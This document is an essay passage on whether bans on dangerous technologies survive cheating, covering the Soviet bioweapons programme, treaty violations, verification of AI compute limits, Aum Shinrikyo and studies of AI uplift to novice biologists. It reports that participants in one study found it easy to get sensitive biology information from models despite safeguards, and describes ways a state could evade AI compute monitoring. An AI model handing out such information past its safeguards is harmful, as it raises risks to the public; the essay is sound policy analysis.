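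At the end of 1971, as diplomats were finishing the text of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a huge expansion of a biological weapons programme that dated from 1928. The programme grew to 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, run by the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and by Biopreparat, a new organisation that passed for a civilian drug maker. At least seven factories stood ready to produce thousands of tons of agents within a year if a major war approached. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the standard history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, puts the staff at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support workers.

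Joy had hoped that scientists would report colleagues who did forbidden work, yet for nearly two decades none of these 65,000 people exposed the programme to the outside world. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that the government classified the programme even more highly than nuclear weapons because it was illegal, and told each participant very little about the rest of it. In the early 1990s, American researchers interviewed senior Soviet military planners for a two-volume study of Soviet strategy, which does not contain the word "biological". A police state can keep a programme this large secret, although most democracies would find that harder.

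### Why the Soviet Union cheated

Part of the motive was to get money for science. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the country's leaders, wanted to rebuild it with new genetic engineering methods. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs but would give full support to one weapon. Zilinskas is not certain the remark is genuine, but former weapons scientists largely agreed that it was Ovchinnikov who had persuaded the leadership. His ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to answer colleagues who thought germ weapons useless to a country with nuclear ones.

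Both men could argue that the Americans were secretly doing the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists at compulsory briefings that the United States was still developing germ weapons. It usually said the Americans had moved the work into universities and companies. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence had seen enough raw reports to know this was false, but may not have told the people who made the decisions.

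American officials had encouraged this belief. Leitenberg reports that from 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that a covert programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. According to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude in their history of the programme that Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they falsely believed that the United States was doing so. It is unknown how much the double agent contributed. The Central Committee papers that have emerged from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, and Soviet spies never found a site for the supposed American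 work.

This history supports only part of the argument against bans. The Soviet Union signed a treaty and then broke it on an enormous scale. But the treaty did not cause the secrecy, since the programme was already secret and began expanding before anyone had signed. Without the treaty, the Soviet Union would presumably have built the weapons anyway, and the United States might have started again in response. The treaty gave neither side a way to see what the other was doing. Inspectors might have found the Soviet factories, and they would have made it harder for Smirnov to claim that the Americans were cheating.

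### Sverdlovsk and the slow exposure

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Officials blamed contaminated meat. When Western newspapers reported the deaths early in 1980, American intelligence agencies re-examined their satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. According to the National Security Archive, the agencies found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, and of a visit by the Soviet defence minister. They concluded that anthrax spores had escaped from the site.

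In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the explanation in the United States that contaminated meat had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Several independent experts who heard them, including the American biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the explanation plausible but wanted more evidence. Meselson could not go to Sverdlovsk to study the outbreak until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

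By then the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reconstructed events in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* from gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, interviews with survivors and relatives, and a list of 68 dead that the government had used to compensate families. They confirmed 66 deaths and identified 11 survivors. They worked out where 66 of these 77 patients had probably been during the first week of April. Sixty of the 66 had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages farther along the same line.

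Weather records pointed to Monday 2 April as the date, because the wind blew along that line for most of that day and hardly ever during the rest of the month. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had begun military reserve classes that day at a base next to Compound 19. The escape was therefore almost certain, but establishing this had taken fifteen years. The escape still did not prove a violation, because officials at the site said they had been working on a vaccine, which the treaty allows.

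In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's main institutes, defected to Britain and provided the evidence that the outbreak could not. British and American officials raised the programme with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents prove that he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it existed and promised to close it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* notes that the programme's full size became clear only because senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

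Even then, outsiders could not confirm that the programme had ended. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let Britain and the United States into its military biological laboratories, but talks on how to arrange the visits had failed by 1996. Western aid did open the former Biopreparat institutes and the agricultural ones, and visitors could satisfy themselves that these had turned to peaceful work. The three main military laboratories remain closed. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, Russia has never properly declared the programme's end, and under Vladimir Putin it has gone back to denying that the programme ever existed.

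Carus (2014), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, calls the program possibly the most serious arms control failure of the Cold War. Defectors can reveal only what they were allowed to see, and Carus warns that historians still know little about how the Soviet military meant to use the weapons and that several codenamed projects remain a complete mystery.

### Other violations of the biological weapons treaty

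Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991. In between, it secretly produced anthrax and other agents (Chyba and Greninger 2004, *Biotechnology and Bioterrorism*). United Nations inspectors and high-level defectors exposed the details after Iraq lost the Gulf War. South Africa, which had ratified the convention, ran a smaller programme in the 1980s, and most people first heard of it through the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's hearings in 1998. The US State Department has said for several years that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, but it has published little of its evidence.

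More than 185 countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, and outsiders have proved violations by only a few. Most of the others probably never wanted biological weapons, so the treaty explains only part of their apparent compliance. Because the treaty has no inspections, a country with no proven violation may also have concealed a weapons program more successfully than Iraq did.

In the 1990s members began six years of negotiations to fill this gap with a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft and left the talks, and it later described the convention as "inherently unverifiable". The convention still has no inspectors. The United States has remained a member throughout, so Hughes is wrong to write that it withdrew from the convention. He is more accurate about its reasons for rejecting the protocol,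 which included the secrecy of American biological defence research and companies' fear of losing commercial secrets. Developing countries also complicated the talks by insisting that the new rules help them to obtain biotechnology.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have spread to far fewer countries than most people expected. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility that there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There were six in 1975, when the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that the world might soon be living in a "nuclear armed crowd". Chyba and Greninger counted eight or nine in 2004. North Korea's first test, in 2006, confirmed it as the ninth, and no country has joined them since.

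Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five countries kept their weapons and all other members promised not to acquire any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count the uranium and plutonium in civilian plants and install seals and cameras. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so they built their bombs without breaking the treaty. Of the more than 180 countries that made the promise, only North Korea is known to have built a bomb.

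Several other countries cheated without getting that far. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme through the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites and found nothing wrong. The programme was discovered only after Iraq's defeat in 1991. Libya gave up a secret programme in 2003. Iran had concealed enrichment work for more than fifteen years when an opposition group revealed its plant at Natanz in 2002. In response to the failure to detect Iraq's programme, the agency drew up stronger rules in 1997, which let inspectors visit undeclared sites in countries that accept them.

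In 1992, within months of their first visits to North Korea, inspectors found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. But detection did not stop the programme. North Korea obstructed further inspections, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors can only warn other governments, which then have to act.

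Countries had several reasons not to build nuclear weapons. Some relied on American protection, and the United States pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan hard to stop work they had begun. Bombs are also expensive, and their materials are hard to make. Still, Chyba and Greninger point out that the world would have ended up with the many nuclear powers Kennedy warned of if governments had accepted that outcome as inevitable. This is a fair answer to critics who think the spread of a technology can't be stopped. But Chyba and Greninger think biology will be far harder to contain, because private and academic laboratories everywhere are advancing it for good reasons.

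### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a complete ban with inspections. Every country belongs to it except Israel, which has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which have done neither. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched them destroy it all. The United States finished last, in July 2023. No other agreement has eliminated all declared stocks of an entire class of weapons of mass destruction.

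The treaty has also had serious violations. Syria joined in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. The investigators had doubted Syria's declaration almost from the start but could not resolve their doubts while Bashar al-Assad was in power. After his fall in December 2024, the organisation said that more than a hundred further sites might have been involved in the programme.

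Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed the last of its chemical weapons. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English town of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. A few grams of poison are much easier to hide than thousands of tonnes, and inspections designed for stockpiles and factories are poorly suited to finding such small amounts.

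Members have also been reluctant to use their strongest tool, the short-notice inspection of another member, and none demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that accuses another may be wrong, reveal its spies, or face a demand for an inspection in return.

### He Jiankui and the edited children

A single scientist committed the best-known violation of a rule in human genetics. In March 2015, 18 scientists and scholars published an appeal in *Science* to "strongly discourage" anyone from making genetically modified babies while society discussed the consequences. The appeal had no legal force, though many countries already banned or restricted the practice. Hank Greely, a law professor who signed it, wrote in Stanford Law School's *Of Science, CRISPR-Cas9, and Asilomar* that he expected few people to try, because hardly any couples needed the procedure to have a healthy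 child. He also thought a person would have to be "criminally reckless, or insane" to attempt it without another decade or more of research.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, attempted it within three years. In November 2018, after a journalist found his clinical trial in a public register, He announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child was born later. He had forged the ethical approval. He had also told several foreign scientists about his plans, but none of them alerted the public. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

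The rule failed to prevent the first violation, but the response was fast and severe, and nobody has confirmed another birth of a gene-edited child. That is encouraging but inconclusive. He Jiankui wanted fame and was preparing to publish, but a doctor and a couple who wanted only a child would have every reason to keep quiet, and an edited child looks like any other.

### What the violations have in common

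| Rule | How others check compliance | Main known violators | Time before firm evidence | Extent of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | No inspectors; intelligence and defectors | Soviet Union, South Africa, and Iraq before it ratified | About 14 years for the Soviet Union | More than 180 members without a publicly proven programme |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Material accounts and inspections | Iraq, Libya, Iran, North Korea | Months for North Korea; over a decade for Iran | One known bomb among more than 180 countries that promised not to build one |
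| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Declarations and inspections | Syria; Russia, according to Britain and its allies | Months or a few years for attacks; longer for hidden sites | All stocks that members declared are gone |
| Appeal against edited babies (2015) | Ethics committees, clinics and national law | He Jiankui | Weeks after the birth | No other confirmed birth |

Banned work does continue in secret, as the critics expected. But violators are a small minority in every row of the table, and most were governments that had shut out foreign inspectors or limited what they could see. The table can include only violators who were caught. The collapse of governments in the Soviet Union, South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Syria offers some reassurance, because it gave outsiders a chance to learn what each had hidden. The surprises they found were all in countries that others already suspected.

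Most of this record comes from states, but Joy worried as much about individuals and small groups. The cult Aum Shinrikyo made nerve gas in its own building in the early 1990s, and the police did not stop it until after its attack on the Tokyo subway. Inspections between governments would hardly have helped. Gronvall (2008), in *The unintended consequences of biosecurity solutions*, raised a similar objection to a proposed worldwide system for reviewing risky biological experiments. She expected some scientists to work around it, some countries to stay out because they saw biotechnology as vital to their economies, and malicious people to ignore it.

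Chyba and Greninger accept that such a system could miss the worst people, but they think the objection misunderstands how terrorists would obtain a weapon. Most groups could not run an advanced research programme, so they would try to copy what legitimate scientists had published. Controlling a few kinds of legitimate experiment would therefore also limit what terrorists could attempt. This answer applies only to groups that depend on published research. Such controls would have made little difference to the Soviet programme, which had thousands of its own scientists.

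### Why countries refuse inspections

Inspections may work better than trust, but governments often reject them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating is only part of the reason, because a country can always prove that it is complying by letting its rivals look around. But those rivals may also learn other things. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learns how the base is laid out and how to attack it. An agreement needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspected country becomes easier to defeat.

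In their model, one country might develop a weapon in secret while another watches it. If the discount for future gains is left out, the first country keeps its promise when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating for one period. The secret work succeeds with probability λ, yields a gain of G if it does, and costs k to attempt. The left-hand side is the expected loss. S is the most the agreement can offer for compliance. The cheat loses S if the work succeeds, because the model assumes that a finished weapon becomes known at once. The cheat also loses S if the work fails but the other side detects it, which happens with probability τ.

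Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, k is 2 and S is 40. A weapon worth 100 gives an expected profit of 8, and an 11 per cent chance of detecting unfinished work is enough to deter the cheat. If the weapon is worth 300, the profit is 28 and the chance of detection has to be 67 per cent. If it is worth 500, the profit is 48, which is more than the cheat could lose, so even perfect detection would not be enough. A rule against a minor weapon may therefore survive with weak monitoring, while inspection alone might be unable to restrain a technology that promised lasting dominance.

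More openness raises τ, but it may also help the watching country win a war. If the advantage is large enough, that country will itself break the agreement and attack. In some cases no amount of openness satisfies both sides, and they continue to arm.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed the weakness of its forces, while France would not accept limits without inspections. Governments did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers likewise covered weapons that each could monitor from outside.

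Secrecy is poor evidence of cheating. After 1991, for example, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even when it no longer had forbidden weapons, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and this contributed to the 2003 war.

How much inspection is enough is partly a political question. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, gives an example in *Proving the Negative* (2026). In early 1963, during talks on banning nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number came from a scientific finding. Each government was deciding how much uncertainty it could accept. The treaty they signed that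 year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political upheaval inside a country, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make its rivals more willing to reach an agreement. Rivals that expect deception may accept one if it includes intensive verification, while those that used to rely on informal understandings settle for light monitoring. Gorbachev's rise fits the first pattern, since the missile treaty he signed in 1987 let American inspectors into Soviet bases. But he was concealing the Soviet biological weapons programme at the same time, so a country that is open about one weapon may still be hiding another.

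### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

Some technologies are easier to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares them by how easily an observer can distinguish military uses from civilian ones and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, according to the paper, states need either better intelligence or more intrusive inspections. If the technology is also widely used, those inspections expose many secrets unrelated to weapons.

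A missile in a fixed silo is relatively easy to inspect because it is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use. Biological work is far harder to inspect. Daley notes that a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may be full of valuable commercial methods. Inspectors would have to look closely and often at thousands of sites whose owners have legitimate reasons to keep them out. This helps explain why members of the Biological Weapons Convention never agreed on inspections, although disputes over trade and defence research also played a part.

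A narrower ban is easier for inspectors to enforce. Nobody can monitor all of genetics, but a ban on making mirror bacteria concerns only a few expert teams, which need unusual ingredients. The smallpox virus officially exists in only two laboratories, one in Russia and one in the United States, so finding it anywhere else would be clear evidence of a violation. Neither mirror bacteria nor the smallpox virus has an everyday use that a violator could give as an excuse.

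For nanotechnology, there is still nothing to inspect, because nobody knows what a factory for self-copying machines would look like or which materials it would need. The microscopes that move single atoms are ordinary university equipment, and companies that make chips or coatings already work at the same scale. A ban on self-copying machines would be easy to obey today, because nobody can build one, but impossible to verify with any confidence. If someone did build one, it could copy itself, so counting machines would be of little use as a check.

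### Checking limits on AI

AI work is easier to hide than missiles but harder to hide than biology. The data centres that train the most capable systems use a great deal of electricity and need powerful cooling, and only a few companies can make the chips. Satellites can see the buildings, and records of power use and chip sales can indicate what is in them. But the same data centre may serve ordinary customers, scientists and intelligence agencies, so satellite images reveal little about the work inside.

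Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. Laboratories and data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint office would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask to visit if the two did not match. The agreement would give each country warning of the other's progress without stopping it. He thinks such an agreement is possible only while neither country expects a short lead to become permanent. G represents the same condition in Coe and Vaynman's model.

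In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation RAND, described six largely independent ways to check an agreement on large-scale AI. Some use security features inside the chips or separate monitoring devices attached to them, while others rely on people, such as interviews and protection for whistleblowers. An agreement that used several at once could still work if one failed. But much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined attempt to defeat it. The methods that rely on people need less new technology, and it was a person who exposed the Soviet programme.

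Monitoring would also reveal more than whether a country is complying. Daley points out that records of chip use could show how quickly a country can gather computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do secret work. Even bare confirmations of compliance might reveal how often a laboratory runs its experiments. He therefore wants systems that release only the answer to the compliance question and let the inspected country confirm that they release nothing more. Researchers have had some success on six small test problems, but this falls far short of what would be needed to protect against a foreign intelligence service. Daley also expects AI to worsen the trade-off between verification and secrecy, since software that helps inspectors spot a forbidden run also helps them draw other conclusions from the same data.

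Some violations would be hard to detect. A country could hide a data centre, or divide a training run among several companies and countries so that no part crossed the limit. A hidden centre would need unrecorded chips, and many of these may already exist. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. With estimates this uncertain, an accurate inventory would be hard to keep.

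Better algorithms would weaken the limit even if everyone obeyed it. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The table below applies that rate to a limit of 10²⁶ operations. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice, and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment.

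| Years after the limit is set | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | About 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | About 4,000 | 6 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | About 500 | 0.7 megawatts |
| 6 | 2 × 10²³ | About 60 | 0.09 megawatts |

At first, inspectors would look for a site that uses as much electricity as a town. Six years later, they would look for a few racks of machines in an ordinary office building, and newer chips would make the equipment even smaller. The rate of progress is uncertain and might slow if an agreement discouraged research. But any limit would have to be lowered regularly, and each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under inspection.

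The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the race towards superintelligence, took this logic far in a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would require governments to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which fit into two servers. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they would defeat the limits on chips. That brings AI governance back to Joy's proposal to limit knowledge, and to the difficulties of inspecting what people study and write.

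A company can also make an existing model more capable without another large training run, because many recent systems perform better when they spend more computation on each question. Daley still thinks training is worth monitoring for now, because it is visible and takes place before the finished model can spread. Inspectors would need to discover a forbidden run quickly, since they can no longer prevent anything once someone has copied the model.

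Daley suggests that the two countries start testing their methods together before they negotiate limits. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and over two decades it developed ideas that later became part of the test ban treaty's monitoring system. He doesn't think there is that much time for AI, so he proposes short trials that governments or independent experts could begin without a treaty.

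## Would those who break a ban gain a dangerous advantage?

Kurzweil thought a ban would give terrorists a monopoly on deadly expertise, but it would also cut violators off from much of what law-abiding laboratories and companies supply. A government can replace much of this itself, while a cult or a lone attacker usually can't.

### What states and small groups need from others

A state can pay for its own laboratories, train scientists for decades and order factories to make what it cannot buy. The Soviet Union did all of this for its secret biological weapons programme, but the genetic engineering methods it adopted in the 1970s came largely from American universities. If a worldwide ban had stopped those universities from developing them, Soviet scientists would have had to invent the methods themselves. They might have succeeded, but it would have taken longer.

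A small group has to get nearly everything from outside. It reads published work, recruits university-trained people, and buys machines made for hospitals and researchers. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that treats lone attackers and states differently for this reason. Governments may be able to block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but they mostly have to rely on deterrence against a state.

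In the earlier calculation, c was the chance that an attempt produces a working weapon. If these accounts are right, a ban should lower c a good deal for small groups and much less for states. Few small groups have tried to make such weapons, so the evidence comes mainly from one that tried very hard.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Most of what outsiders know about its biological weapons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study based on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. In the summary *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, calls the cult's biological weapons programme the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have run.

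By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had studied virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult also bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union and land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members staffed the factories, often without knowing what the factories were for.

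Asahara at first taught that he and his followers would help avert an apocalypse, and later that it was inevitable and only they would survive. After the cult lost badly in Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, he decided to cause the apocalypse himself. That year his followers tried to make botulinum toxin, an extremely powerful bacterial poison. By the study's estimate, they made about 450 tonnes of liquid, which they sprayed from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. One member reportedly slipped into a production tank and almost drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

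The cult then turned to anthrax. In 1993 it made 10 to 20 tonnes of liquid containing the bacteria and spread some of it from the roof of one of its buildings in a residential area. Neighbours complained of the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. The bacteria belonged to a strain used in vaccines. As far as anyone knows, they harmed nobody, including the cult members who breathed them in.

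The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts three deliberate releases of the nerve agent sarin within a year. In March 1994 an attempt to kill the leader of a rival sect contaminated the attackers instead. In June an attack in Matsumoto killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 the cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring more than 5,500. Each death toll includes one victim who died years later.

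According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy who led the study, said at its launch that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." The head of the cult's biological work knew viruses but had little practical experience with bacteria. Bleek adds that the cult probably never had a dangerous strain. Even with one, it would have struggled to grow it, handle it safely and spread it effectively.

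Secrecy made the cult's work harder. It did not order bacteria from the collections that supply laboratories because it feared that the police could trace the purchase. When the police arrested three of its leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It did not resume biological work in earnest until 1992. A group hiding from a ban would face the same problems, and more of them if the ban made suppliers more careful.

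However, Bleek blames the cult's carelessness as much as the difficulty of the task, and a more patient group might do better. Some attacks require much less skill. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon with salmonella and made about 750 people ill, though nobody died. Investigators took a year to realise it was an attack.

Aum Shinrikyo failed to make effective biological weapons in Japan, a country with excellent universities, where biology research was legal and the group's members could read any journal. It is hard to see how a ban would have made them more capable. But a ban on new research would not have prevented their sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, because German chemists had discovered sarin in 1938.

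### Skill that papers do not teach

The cult lacked tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find difficult to write down. A written method may tell a beginner to keep cells healthy, but an experienced biologist can see through a microscope that something is wrong and guess the cause. If attackers need years of such practice, a published method is of limited use to them. But many more people could carry out an attack if machines can do the work or an AI system can teach the skill.

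Some synthetic biologists, who design and build living systems, have tried to make biology as predictable as other kinds of engineering, so that it takes less craft. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes the dilemma this creates for them. If they succeed, outsiders may find the field easier to misuse, but if the work still takes craft, misuse stays difficult and they have achieved less than they claim. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* challenges the common assumption that biology is already becoming easier to do, and that cheap DNA and online gene sequences have brought dangerous work within reach of people outside professional laboratories.

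This dispute matters for relinquishment because law-abiding researchers and companies are the ones making biology easier. An amateur may buy a machine that replaces ten years of training, but does not invent it. A ban that stopped companies from developing such machines would protect the skill barrier, but would also make medical research slower and more expensive.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, argue that people already rely on this barrier too much. They think people can learn basic hand skills within days under supervision and within weeks without it, while diagnosing a completely new kind of failure takes years of experience. They believe the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills. To show that these skills are common, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biology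 and related subjects that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 or so students who enter an international competition to engineer living things each year.

These students usually have teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask when something goes wrong, so their success is weak evidence about someone working alone in secret. But the degrees show that many people already have the training an attacker would need. Attacks may be rare mainly because so few of these people want to carry one out. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says most people "don't want to do terrorism", and the article adds that those who do rarely have the expertise. Joy had made a similar point when he said it was lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician.

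AI could weaken that protection by giving expertise to people who already want to do harm. It has clearly made the theoretical part easier. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the parts they took, while the latest AI models scored between 55 and 61 per cent. But Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted in the article, says that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting DNA or RNA into cells and hoping for a virus. According to the article, a textbook alone cannot teach someone why a delicate experiment has failed or how to fix it.

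### Whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory

The best direct evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The other 76 could use only the internet. The companies' filters against dangerous biological requests were switched off for the trial.

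Each participant worked alone, without a teacher, in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers who marked the results did not know which group each sample came from. Before the trial began, they chose as their main measure the share of people who completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference.

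The AI group did do better on some parts of the work. 69 per cent of them managed to keep human cells alive, against 55 per cent of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. More of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

Because so few people had finished the central tasks, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, or multiplied it by more than two and a half. They did this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

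The trial did not test making a whole weapon. If the estimate applied to that too, a c of 0.1 would rise to 0.14 (range about 0.07 to 0.26). With the other numbers in the earlier example unchanged, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.20 to 0.28 a year.

The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. With the low success rates they got, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. On the other hand, participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never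 uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

Most specialists had expected AI to help much more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 experts and experienced forecasters to predict the result. Their median prediction was that 12 per cent would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, at 30 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it.

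The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After they learned the result, their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When the researchers asked them to imagine a repeat in which AI users were five times as likely to succeed, the median estimate was 0.7 per cent. They evidently thought a lack of skill was only one of several things stopping an attack.

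In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND, offered a different explanation of the result. It looked at one task in which participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before starting work at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The others had often received bad advice from a model. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the bench among those with the right materials and method was up to 41 per cent (12 of 29), compared with the 21 per cent (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

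If that is right, poor manual skill caused less of the failure than the first analysis suggested, and better advice might produce a larger effect. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. But the 29 people who planned correctly may also have been the most able participants, so the others might not have done as well at the bench with the same advice. Nobody has published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

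AI already makes a large difference on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them. Almost 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, despite the safeguards.

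### People who already have the skill

Beginners are the easiest people to test but may not be the most dangerous users. Writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, one of the trial's senior researchers pointed out that it examined only one threat, an untrained person attempting laboratory work. He thought that studies of expert teams developing new weapons would be much harder to run, and wanted researchers to begin testing ways to run them.

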